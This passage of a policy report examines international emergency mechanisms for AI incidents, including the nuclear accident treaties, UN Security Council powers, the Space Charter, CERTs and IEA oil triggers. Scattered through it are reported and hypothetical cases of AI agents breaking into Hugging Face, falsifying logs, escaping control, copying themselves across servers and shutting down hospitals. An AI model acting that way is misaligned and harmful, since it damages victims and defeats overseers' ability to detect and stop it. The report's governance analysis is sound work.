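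The parties disagree on whether a reportable accident has already taken place. The National Commission for Radiation Protection of Ukraine claimed that Russia's invasion had caused a large-scale radiation accident and alleged a breach of the notification treaty. In its report on the first two months of the war, the IAEA recorded no radioactive release at Zaporizhzhia and judged that radiation levels near Chernobyl posed no danger to the public.

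### How often states have invoked the conventions

It is hard to say exactly how often either treaty has been used. States send the IAEA many reports that the notification treaty does not require, as Ukraine did in February 2022, and the same contact points handle both these and the mandatory reports. Few publicly known events have met the treaty's conditions for mandatory notification. Fukushima clearly did. The ruthenium release may have too, but no state gave notice.

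Governments have used the assistance treaty more, mostly after smaller accidents. Besides Brazil, Panama sought help under it in 2001 after a hospital gave cancer patients too much radiation, and Georgia did so around the start of 2002 after woodcutters found abandoned radioactive sources in a forest. In such cases, the government needed doctors or equipment and had little to lose by asking. But even help of this kind is hard to attribute to the treaty alone, because the IAEA can also help its members under its own statute. It cited both the statute and the treaty when it handled Ukraine's request for equipment.

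### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear solution would fail for AI.

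In both nuclear and AI accidents, the operator may have reasons to keep quiet, and victims may need help within hours from the few places that have most of the expertise. Several AI proposals copy the 1986 treaties because of these similarities.

Nuclear and AI accidents differ most in what outsiders can measure. Swedish technicians discovered the Chernobyl accident using only their own instruments, and used the wind direction to work out where to look. An AI intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers, but the traces from the July attack on Hugging Face did not show whose agents were responsible. Unlike radioactive material, agents can also falsify the logs used to detect them. If an AI accident damages nothing outside the developer's systems, other countries may not detect it, even when a dangerous model has escaped control.

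Unlike a reactor, a model can also run in many countries at once. Suppose a Brazilian firm uses an American company's model on servers in Ireland, and the model attacks a hospital in Kenya. Brazil, the United States and Ireland might each have jurisdiction or control over part of the system, and each could leave notification to the others. Even in the dispute over Zaporizhzhia, which involves only two states, lawyers have to argue about which one has the duty to notify.

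The threshold would also be harder to write. Radiation experts disagreed about safe limits in 1986, but they could measure the radioactivity of milk in common units. No such unit exists for the danger from an AI agent that has copied itself to an unknown number of servers. An AI treaty could instead list events that states must always report, as the WHO's rules do for a few diseases.

The assistance treaty may be easier to adapt to AI. After the Medicare portal intrusion, for example, Australia could have asked for foreign specialists to examine its logs, under terms on cost, secrecy and command that governments had already agreed. But many of those specialists work for AI companies, and one of those companies might have caused the accident. Hatz also cites Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation between rival powers, which found that help with the more complex technologies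 required a high degree of trust.

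## The UN Security Council and the Secretary-General in emergencies

The UN Security Council can order governments to act, a power the 1986 nuclear conventions gave to nobody. If the fifteen-member Council finds that an event threatens peace, it can give orders that all 193 UN members must obey. No other international body could do this in an AI emergency. But each of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block a decision, and most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

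### The steps in Chapter VII

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Council's powers in rough order of severity. The Council used all of them after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990:

1. **The finding (Article 39).** The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. On the day of the invasion it found a breach of the peace.
2. **Provisional measures (Article 40).** To stop a situation from getting worse, the Council can call for temporary steps that don't prejudge who is in the right. It demanded that same day that Iraq withdraw and that both countries negotiate.
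3. **Measures short of force (Article 41).** The Council can require states to cut off trade, diplomatic relations, and transport, postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication", completely or in part. Four days after the invasion it ordered a trade embargo.
4. **Force (Article 42).** If other measures are inadequate, the Council can turn to military action. It has no army, so in practice it authorises willing states. In November it authorised them to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991.

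The Council may skip steps, and it usually stops well before force.

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts this duty above their duties under other treaties. States must comply when the Council "decides" something under Chapter VII, but they often don't have to when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to act.

A Council decision needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto, so the Council could authorize force against Iraq even though China abstained. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto Chapter VII measures against an American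 company's model.

### What the Council could order in an AI emergency

Suppose an American company loses control of its AI agents. Copies run on rented servers in a dozen countries and have shut down hospitals in three of them. The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Security Council could decide that this is one if nine members voted in favor and no permanent member vetoed it.

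The Security Council might begin with provisional measures, calling on states to have the agents suspended and their logs preserved, without deciding whether the company was negligent or a government was secretly involved. Under Article 41, it could then require every state to make hosting companies shut down the copies, block traffic from listed addresses and hand over records to investigators. The drafters had telegraphs and radio in mind in 1945, but the article's phrase "other means of communication" easily covers an internet connection. The article also allows partial interruptions, so the Council could cut off one data centre and leave the rest of the country online.

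The Security Council gives emergency orders to states. It can put a company on a sanctions list, but a bank or cloud provider acts on that list because national law requires it to. A government without a suitable law might need weeks to pass one. If copies of an AI system are running on computers that nobody has located, an order to switch them off achieves little.

Broad orders could also harm the victims of an AI attack. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council in September 2026 that his company had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A Council order requiring states to block foreign models during that attack might have taken away the company's best defence.

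It is also unclear whether an AI event fits Article 39. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the implications of AI for finding a threat to the peace as "underdeveloped". The Council's founders designed it to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and an AI attack may involve neither. This is an obstacle to sanctions, which need a target. It is less of an obstacle to finding a threat to the peace, because the Council has already done so for an event that had no perpetrator.

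### How the Council has widened "threat to the peace"

On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council declared that any act of international terrorism is a threat to peace. On 28 September it adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them refuge. Earlier orders under Chapter VII had mostly concerned one country or conflict and were meant to end with it. Resolution 1373 named no country and had no end date, and it is still in force 25 years later.

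Resolution 1540, of 28 April 2004, went further in one respect, because no particular attack prompted it. The Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was itself a threat to peace. It required states to pass laws to keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and to secure the materials for making them.

Critics objected that fifteen states were legislating for all the others, which would normally choose whether to join a treaty. Supporters answered that a treaty would take years and that the states most in need of controls might stay out. Compliance was slow even though the order was binding. States were supposed to report on their laws within six months, but two years later 62 of the UN's 191 members had not done so.

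Some AI emergencies would already fall under these findings. If an AI system helped a private group build a biological weapon, the Council could rely on Resolution 1540. The findings would also cover a terrorist attack carried out with AI. In February 2026 the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office told the Council that Islamic State and its affiliates were increasingly using AI for recruitment, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). The findings are harder to apply to AI agents that escape from a company by accident, with no terrorist or weapon involved.

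The closest precedent for an AI emergency is Resolution 2177, on Ebola in West Africa. On 18 September 2014 the Security Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, although no government or armed group had caused it. The Council reasoned that the epidemic could undo Liberia and Sierra Leone's recovery from civil war and lead to unrest. The vote was unanimous, and more than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, a record at the time.

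Despite this finding, the Council ordered nothing and only called on states to lift their travel and border restrictions and urged them to send medical staff, field hospitals and supplies. The day after the vote, the Secretary-General set up the first UN mission for a health emergency. It is hard to say how much help the resolution itself brought, because President Obama had announced the largest American deployment, of about 3,000 troops, two days before the vote, and many governments kept their travel bans.

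### COVID-19 and the 153-day wait

The Council took 41 days to respond to the WHO's emergency declaration on Ebola. After the declaration on COVID-19, it took 153.

On 23 March 2020 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a ceasefire in every war so that governments and aid workers could deal with Covid-19. France and Tunisia drafted a Security Council resolution supporting the appeal. American diplomats first wanted the text to say that the virus came from China, which China would not accept. The two governments then argued over the WHO. China wanted the Council to express support for it, but the Trump administration, which had suspended payments to the WHO and accused it of favouring China, refused to have it mentioned. In May the drafters tried the phrase "specialized health agencies", which the United States also rejected.

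The Council adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July. As a compromise, the text left out the WHO but cited an earlier General Assembly resolution that mentioned the WHO. The Council demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, with an exception for operations against terrorist groups such as Islamic State.

By the time the Council acted, the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla army, had observed a ceasefire for the month of April in response to Guterres's appeal and resumed fighting in May. The Council said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement. This was weaker than its 2014 finding that Ebola was a threat to peace, although Ebola had killed about 2,600 people at the time of that finding and COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000.

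This is among the clearest cases of politicization in the record of any emergency body. Some disagreements were about substance, since Russia and the United States both wanted to protect their counter-terrorism operations. But the longest dispute was over whether to name an organisation, which had no bearing on whether the pandemic endangered peace. An AI resolution could easily stall over wording too, since Washington now says "super intelligence" and Beijing says "AI".

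### Vetoes and speed

The threat of a veto was enough to keep the sponsors of the COVID-19 resolution from calling a vote, so counts of vetoes understate how often the permanent members prevent action. The Council still acts often, however. In 2024 it adopted 46 resolutions, while vetoes blocked seven drafts. Four of those drafts concerned Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN. Russia vetoed another, an American and Japanese text on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989.

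The Council can act within hours when no permanent member has an interest in delay:

| Event | Counting from | First response by the Council | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 2 August 1990 | Demand for withdrawal | 0 |
| Attacks on the United States | 11 September 2001 | Finding on terrorism; binding duties on all states after 17 days | 1 |
| Ebola in West Africa | WHO declaration, 8 August 2014 | Resolution 2177 | 41 |
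| COVID-19 | WHO declaration, 30 January 2020 | Resolution 2532 | 153 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Russia vetoed the draft | 1 |

Five well-known cases cannot give a reliable average, but a 2020 article by Martin Binder and Jonathan Golub in *International Studies Quarterly* examined more systematically how long civil wars take to reach the Council's agenda. Some got there within days, others took years or decades, and some never did. The speed depended partly on the interests of the permanent members, but also on the number of civilian deaths, the effects on neighbouring countries and the interests of the ten elected members. Reaching the agenda is only the first step, however, and no veto applies at that stage.

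### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly created a way around the veto in 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking action on Korea. Under its Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can take up a threat to peace if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from doing its job. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto it.

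The General Assembly can act quickly when a veto blocks the Security Council. Two days after Russia vetoed the Ukraine resolution in February 2022, the Council voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly, despite Russia's vote against it. On 2 March, six days after the invasion began, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not, and the resolution was not legally binding because the Assembly can only recommend such action. The Assembly could also recommend that states suspend a dangerous AI model, but the developer's government could lawfully ignore the recommendation.

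A recommendation on peace and security also needs two-thirds of the states that vote for or against, and that majority is not guaranteed on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU objected. A two-thirds majority would have required 91 votes. The draft was about development rather than danger, and states might well vote differently in an emergency that had taken their hospitals offline.

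### The Secretary-General's Article 99 letter

Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention any matter that he or she thinks may threaten peace. The Council's president must then call a meeting, but the article does not require the Council to do anything more. Article 99 is the closest thing the Secretary-General has to a power to declare an emergency. He or she can use it without anyone's vote or consent, and its wording is broad enough to cover an AI event.

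Secretaries-General have expressly invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter only a handful of times. Dag Hammarskjöld did so on 13 July 1960 over the Congo, where the army had mutinied and Belgian troops had intervened. The Council met that night and authorised military assistance before morning, and UN soldiers began to arrive the next day. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, 13 Council members voted to demand a ceasefire, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Both invocations led to a vote within two days, so the outcomes differed because of what the permanent members wanted.

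Guterres did not use Article 99 for COVID-19. A Secretary-General has reasons to use it sparingly. A letter that leads to a veto publicly shows how little the office can do, and the permanent members can also veto candidates for the job. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and at the start of November the Council was still planning straw polls on his successor, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

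### The Emergency Platform

After the pandemic, in a March 2023 policy brief, Guterres proposed that the General Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in the event of a "complex global shock", meaning an event that does serious harm in many countries and several sectors at once. The examples included pandemics, the release of a biological agent, a major event in space and large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace. A runaway AI system could have qualified under the cyberspace example or under a final category for unforeseen risks.

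The platform would have been a set of procedures, not a new agency. The Secretary-General would have consulted the presidents of the Assembly and the Council, the governments most affected and the relevant UN bodies, and then decided alone, without a vote, whether an emergency had begun and the platform should start. Governments, development banks, companies and others would have met and made commitments, but the platform could not have ordered anyone to act. Each platform would have run for a limited period.

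Several governments thought this gave the Secretary-General too much power, and some feared that it would duplicate the work of the WHO and other bodies or be used to interfere in their domestic affairs. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, member states kept the idea of a complex global shock and recognised the Secretary-General's role in bringing states together, but dropped the platform and the standing authority. Instead, they asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing powers, in consultation with states and without duplicating other bodies.

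By early December 2026 the General Assembly had not given the Secretary-General any further powers. His existing powers allow some improvisation. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without asking for a new mandate. He could set up a similar group for an AI emergency, but he would have to decide on its members, procedures and contacts while responding to it.

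### AI on the Council's agenda since 2023

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under a British presidency. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place for the discussion.

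The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The British delegate, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. Nine months later, after a change of president, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the American government totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The American position might change again, though not necessarily in time for an emergency.

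France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was in New York that day and disclosed the Medicare portal intrusion, 97 days after it happened.

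The briefers asked mainly for better notification. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents. As reported, none of these proposals would let anyone declare an emergency, although Altman's classification system would need someone to decide how serious an incident was.

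The permanent members disagreed about the UN's role:

- France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. It argued that frontier AI is the Council's business because it makes knowledge with dangerous uses in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that companies could not be left to protect the public, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also called for stronger defences against AI accidents.
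- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.
- Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted countries to share good practice and build up their own expertise.
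- Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported.

The American position, like Trump's remarks at Shenzhen, leaves no room for a standing emergency power over AI, but the administration might accept a single resolution after an attack if it wanted the Council's help against a foreign system. Russia's condition would be just as restrictive, because a consensus rule gives every participant a veto. Of the five permanent members, only China is reported to have asked for emergency response mechanisms, though it may not want the Council to run them. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that at a further debate on 24 November, Fu supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology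 but warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". Beijing could see a finding that an AI accident threatens peace as an example of such overstretching.

Latvia, which held the Council presidency in November, said the Council would leave the writing of global AI rules to the General Assembly. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) noted that Latvia and Greece had created an informal expert group on emerging technology, which first met on 18 November. *Aware but Unwired* had listed the lack of regular technical advice among the Council's main gaps and judged that the permanent members would not agree on a formal new body. The group might help Council members understand an AI incident, but it cannot make a finding under Article 39.

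## Disaster networks that are activated by a single request

Some disaster networks start work after one phone call, whereas the Security Council acts only after a vote. An authorised person asks for help, a duty officer checks the request, and the members send what they can. Nobody has to vote or determine that an emergency exists.

### The International Charter on Space and Major Disasters

After an earthquake or flood, rescuers need to know which roads and buildings are still intact. Satellites can show this, but most countries have none suited to the job. In 2000 the European, French and Canadian space agencies agreed to supply images free of charge after disasters anywhere in the world. Under the *Text of the Charter* (International Charter Space and Major Disasters, 2000), members cooperate voluntarily, exchange no money and promise only their "best endeavours". Any member can leave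 with 180 days' notice.

The Charter's *What is the Charter?* lists seventeen space agencies and satellite operators as members, including the American, Russian, Chinese and Indian agencies. La República's *Agencia Espacial del Perú activa el satélite PeruSAT-1* (2026) reported that Peru's agency has officially taken part since June 2026, but it may still be contributing images as a non-member, as it did in 2024. The Charter was activated for the thousandth time on 3 November 2025, after an earthquake in Afghanistan, according to its *1,000 activations for the International Charter*. The 1,052nd activation was for a flood in Nepal in August 2026.

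Most requests come from "authorised users", usually national disaster agencies. At first only agencies in member countries had this status. Since 2012 any country's disaster agency has been able to apply, and its staff must complete training and a simulated request. The Charter's *Annual Report 2024* counts 98 authorised users in 87 countries. Other countries can make requests through a neighbour, the UN or an Asian partner organisation.

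| Who made the request | Activations in 2024 |
|---|---|
| An authorised user, for its own country | 41 |
| An authorised user, for another country | 2 |
| A UN body | 26 |
| The Asian Disaster Reduction Centre, for countries in Asia and the Pacific | 16 |

UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, made 22 of the 26 UN requests, according to the Charter's *Global Reach*.

### From the phone call to the map

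The Charter's *Charter Activation Process* sets out the steps:

1. The authorised user phones an operator, who is on duty at all hours, and sends in a form. The form used in the United States requires a contact, the type of event, the area and the date, according to USGS's *Activation Process*. (The USGS is the US Geological Survey.)
2. The operator checks the caller's identity and makes sure that the form is complete. Neither check concerns how severe the disaster is.
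3. An on-call officer works out which satellites can photograph the area soonest and drafts a plan.
4. Members point their satellites at the area if they can.
5. A project manager collects the images, specialists turn them into maps, and the project manager sends these to the user.

The disaster must be sudden, and the request must arrive within ten days of it, according to *International Charter Space and Major Disasters* by UN-SPIDER, a UN programme on the use of space data in disasters. Droughts, wars and refugee crises do not qualify. Satellite Observation's *25 years of the Disasters Charter* (2025) argues that leaving out war keeps the arrangement apolitical, so that rivals can share images. Because the exclusion depends on a disaster's cause rather than its location, members were able to respond to a flood in the Palestinian territories in November 2024, while the war in Gaza continued.

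An activation has no fixed end date. The project manager typically closes it within several weeks, and nobody has to determine first that the emergency is over. The project manager must then report on the activation within 45 days of its start, but many of these reports are late.

Refusals are rare. In 2024 the operators received 89 requests, which led to 85 activations. They merged two requests about the same storm, and users withdrew three others. Two of the withdrawn requests were mistakes, and the third concerned a storm that changed course before it reached the Dominican Republic. The annual report lists no refusals, possibly because trained users know the exclusions and don't call about a war or a drought.

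The network responds to requests quickly but takes longer to deliver images and maps. In 2024 staff handled the average request within two hours. Images taken after the disaster arrived within six hours in 13 activations and within a day in another 15, together a third of the total. The first map reached the user within a day in only ten cases, and most often took up to four days. Delivery takes longer because a satellite has to pass overhead, cloud can hide the ground from optical cameras, and someone has to interpret the images.

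### Nepal, 26 August 2026

On the morning of 26 August 2026, part of a glacier broke off Langtang Lirung, a mountain near Nepal's border with China. The response went as follows, in Nepal time except where noted:

- 8.37 am. The glacier collapsed, according to Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Langtang Collapse* (2026). Within three minutes of the impact, debris was moving down the valley at about 50 metres a second.
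- About 9.15 am. The flood entered the Bhote Koshi river from the Tibetan side, according to the Charter's *Flood in Nepal* (2026).
- About 10.40 am. The American satellite Landsat 9 took an image of the area, as the European Space Agency reported in ESA's *Nepal flash flood imaged by satellites* (2026).
- 2.58 pm. The activation began, according to the same *Flood in Nepal* record. This was a little over six hours after the collapse if the operator logged the time in Nepal's time zone, and about twelve hours after it if the operator used UTC.
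- 27 August. A European satellite, Sentinel-2, photographed the swollen river. The UN's humanitarian office was helping to obtain images, according to Khaleej Times' *Nepal-Tibet flash floods* (2026). In the evening GDACS (2026), a disaster alert service of the UN and the European Commission, announced that the EU's own mapping service, Copernicus, had started work too.
- 28 August. By this date Peru had sent images from its satellite PeruSAT-1.
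- 31 August. Analysts issued damage maps, which Sentinel Asia's *Flash Flood in Rasuwa District, Nepal on 26 August, 2026* (2026) collects. One of them, by a space centre in Dubai, used images from 26 August.

Landsat 9 took its image before the activation, probably on a routine pass. The request brought in more satellites and people to interpret their images. The Dubai centre's map still came five days after the images it was based on, though rescuers may have had other maps sooner.

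Survivors told the UN's coordinator in Nepal that they lost everything within one or two minutes, so images could help only with search and relief. By 6 September at least 1,384 people were dead and more than 5,500 missing in the two countries, according to Khaleej Times' *UN's Nepal chief makes emotional plea for flood-ravaged country* (2026). Many communities were still cut off, and rescuers who learn from a map that a road is gone still need another way in.

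### Rescue teams, European aid and emergency telecommunications

Other networks send people and equipment, which requires the affected government's consent. UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) teams consist of experienced emergency managers who can usually leave within 48 hours. The government or the UN's senior official in the country requests a team, which assesses the damage and helps coordinate foreign aid. The service is free of charge.

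The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), founded in 1991, sets common standards for international rescue teams. After a large earthquake, dozens of foreign teams may land at one airport, some of them without the right equipment. Experts from other countries test each team against the standards. A team in the top class, called "heavy", must be able to work at two sites at once, day and night, for ten days. A government that asks for help therefore knows beforehand what a heavy team can do. The IAEA's list of nuclear experts and equipment has a similar purpose.

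Any country can ask for help through the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which links the EU's members and several neighbours. A centre in Brussels, staffed around the clock, passes on the request. Governments offer what they can spare, and the affected country accepts or declines each offer. Semana's *Copernicus* (2026) reported that within two days of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia on 10 August 2026, the EU's delegation announced that the EU had activated the mechanism. Semana's *UNGRD activó protocolo internacional que revelará impactantes imágenes satelitales* reported that Colombia's disaster agency activated the Space Charter itself. Colombia could use both networks without waiting for anyone to rank the earthquake.

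Help can also be held up at customs when a relief team has no licence to import or use its satellite phones and radios. Under the Tampere Convention, a 1998 treaty that took effect in 2005, a state that accepts telecommunications help must remove barriers such as import restrictions and slow licensing, as far as its own law allows. It must also give foreign staff certain immunities. The state keeps control of the operation and may refuse any offer.

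### Computer emergency response teams and WannaCry

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) are the closest existing equivalent to a disaster network for AI. They help organisations stop attacks on their computers and repair the damage. The United States funded the first one in 1988, after a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of machines. In 1990 several teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams from governments, companies and universities.

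FIRST runs no emergency operations of its own. Existing members vouch for a new team, so a Japanese analyst who phones an unfamiliar team in Brazil has some reason to trust it. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far the recipient may pass a message on. A team can share a finding it only half understands under a "red" label, which bars recipients from passing it to anyone else, including the press.

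On Friday 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began to spread between computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Spanish and American response teams issued public alerts the same day. European teams compared findings through a new EU network, and Microsoft released a fix even for versions of Windows that it no longer supported.

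Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in England, took the decisive step against WannaCry. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it that afternoon. WannaCry was built to stop if it could reach the address, so most new infections did no damage. Infected computers kept contacting the address, which let responders identify them and warn their owners.

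The teams could respond without anyone declaring an emergency or identifying the attacker. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December, seven months later. But the teams could not make anyone follow their advice. Microsoft had published a patch in March, and England's health service had told its hospitals to install it. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the infected health organisations had been running unpatched or outdated systems. The attack led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. It is hard to say how much worse it would have been without the response teams, since Hutchins did not need the network to find the address.

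CERTs have been less successful than the Space Charter at keeping politics out. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, and Russian and Belarusian teams after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By contrast, Russia's space agency remained in the Charter and helped write its 2024 annual report. The details of software flaws that CERTs share are more useful to an attacker than pictures of a flood.

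### Why one request is enough

A request imposes no duties on others, so the low threshold isn't dangerous. A space agency with no satellite in the right place doesn't contribute, so it has no reason to demand a vote on whether a flood in Chad is serious enough to justify a request.

A mistaken request also does little harm. When the storm missed the Dominican Republic, the request had wasted only some staff time. The WHO Director-General cannot withdraw a declaration so easily, because airlines and trading partners may have reacted within hours. The project manager usually closes an activation within weeks, so a government need not worry that it has started something it can't stop.

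Finally, requesting help doesn't involve blaming anyone. Members responded to six oil spills in 2024, including one in Russia, without having to decide who had spilled the oil. Users must also confirm that they won't take legal action against the members over the help they receive or fail to receive. A member can therefore send a map made in a hurry without fearing a lawsuit if the map omits a collapsed bridge.

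### What the low threshold costs

The Charter's free help attracts requests, and its activations rose from 51 in 2022 to 85 in 2024. The 2024 activations brought in 28,359 images, more than half of them from American commercial satellites. Analysts did not use all of them, and images too coarse to show the damage gave project managers extra work. Still, the Charter was hardly flooded with trivial requests. It covered 53 of the 550 natural disasters that an international database recorded in 2024, and most of those 53 were severe.

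The more serious problem is that some disasters lead to no request. Two of the ten deadliest in 2024, floods in Niger and Pakistan that killed 395 and 368 people, brought no activation, although both countries had authorised users. The two countries may have used other mapping services, a reason the annual report lists for why activations vary. Governments and communities handled the vast majority of recent disasters without asking for outside help, according to the *World Disasters Report 2026* from the IFRC, the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation.

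People can die when aid depends on a government's consent. On 6 February 2023, earthquakes struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria. Türkiye appealed for help the same day, and thousands of foreign rescuers arrived. Very few reached the part of north-west Syria that the government did not control. The UN's first aid convoy crossed the border on 9 February, when most people under the rubble were probably dead. A week after the earthquakes, Syria's government agreed to open two more crossings. The Space Charter covered both countries, since satellites don't need a government's permission to pass over its territory. Its members may even act without a request.

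### What an AI network could supply

If an AI network had existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a response team acting for Hugging Face could have phoned the network's duty officer. The officer would have confirmed the team's identity and sent the times and addresses of the attack to every member developer, and each developer would have searched its logs for matching traffic. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own, and a request like this might have shortened that time considerably.

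The network could also lend specialists to a country that has few, and warn other likely targets under a traffic-light label. Developers could give responders supervised access to a model to reproduce its behaviour. They could also lend less restricted models for defence, which Hugging Face could not get from American companies in July. Governments would need to remove legal obstacles in advance, as in the Tampere Convention, because logs often contain personal data that a company may not legally send abroad.

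Such a network could not compel a developer to search its logs honestly, hand them over or switch off a model. It also could not make a hospital install a fix, make a government admit investigators, or recall copies of a model that anyone can download. All of these steps require national law or an order that binds states.

Two features of the Space Charter, its promise not to sue and its exclusion of war, would not carry over easily to an AI network. Space agencies don't cause the natural disasters they respond to, but an AI developer asked for help may have caused the attack. A promise not to sue should therefore cover mistakes in the help and not the original damage. The Charter excludes war to stay out of politics, and its operators can usually tell a flood from a bombardment. In the first days of the July attack, nobody outside OpenAI could have told an escaped test from a hostile operation.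 An AI network that excluded hostile acts would have to wait until it knew whether an attack was hostile before it helped anyone. It would do better to respond first and leave the question of blame to others, as the CERTs did with WannaCry.

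## National powers that an international decision sets off

A disaster network cannot force a company to hand over its logs or switch off a model. Legislators can give a minister or regulator that power in advance, to be used only if an outside body finds that an emergency exists. Otherwise, a parliament may need weeks to pass such a law during the emergency.

No country has such a law for AI. Governments have tried the idea, or something close to it, for oil shortages, sanctions, vaccines and pandemic finance.

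### The oil-sharing trigger of 1974

In October 1973 several Arab states cut their oil production from about 20.8 million barrels a day to 15.8 million to pressure Israel's supporters. The importing countries had no agreed way to share the oil that was left. The next year, sixteen of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). The current version of its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), requires each member to hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports and to have a plan ready for cutting consumption.

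The treaty has three main triggers, all measured against recent consumption:

- Article 13. The members together lose at least 7 per cent of their supply, or can reasonably expect to. Each must cut its consumption by 7 per cent, and they share the available oil.
- Article 14. The loss is at least 12 per cent. Each member must cut its consumption by 10 per cent, and again they share.
- Article 17. A single member's consumption falls by more than 7 per cent. It bears the first 7 per cent itself, and the others supply the rest.

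Under Article 19, the IEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, determines whether a loss has reached one of these levels. A committee of members checks the data within 48 hours and reports within another 48. The Governing Board, on which every member government sits, must meet within 48 hours of the report. The measures go ahead unless the Board stops or changes them within another 48 hours, and members have 15 days to carry them out. The decision therefore takes at most eight days, and the whole process takes at most 23.

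Unusually, once the Secretariat makes a finding, the measures go ahead unless governments vote to stop them, which takes a special majority with votes weighted partly by oil consumption. The Secretariat also can't block action by doing nothing. If it makes no finding within 72 hours of a member's request, that member can take the matter to the committee and then to the Board, which can start the measures by an ordinary majority.

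Suppose the sharing applied to two members that each consume a million barrels of oil a day. One produces half its oil and the other imports all of it. If a war cut the importer's supply by 200,000 barrels a day, the loss would be 10 per cent of their combined consumption, enough to trigger Article 13 but not Article 14.

| Thousand barrels a day | Producer | Importer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
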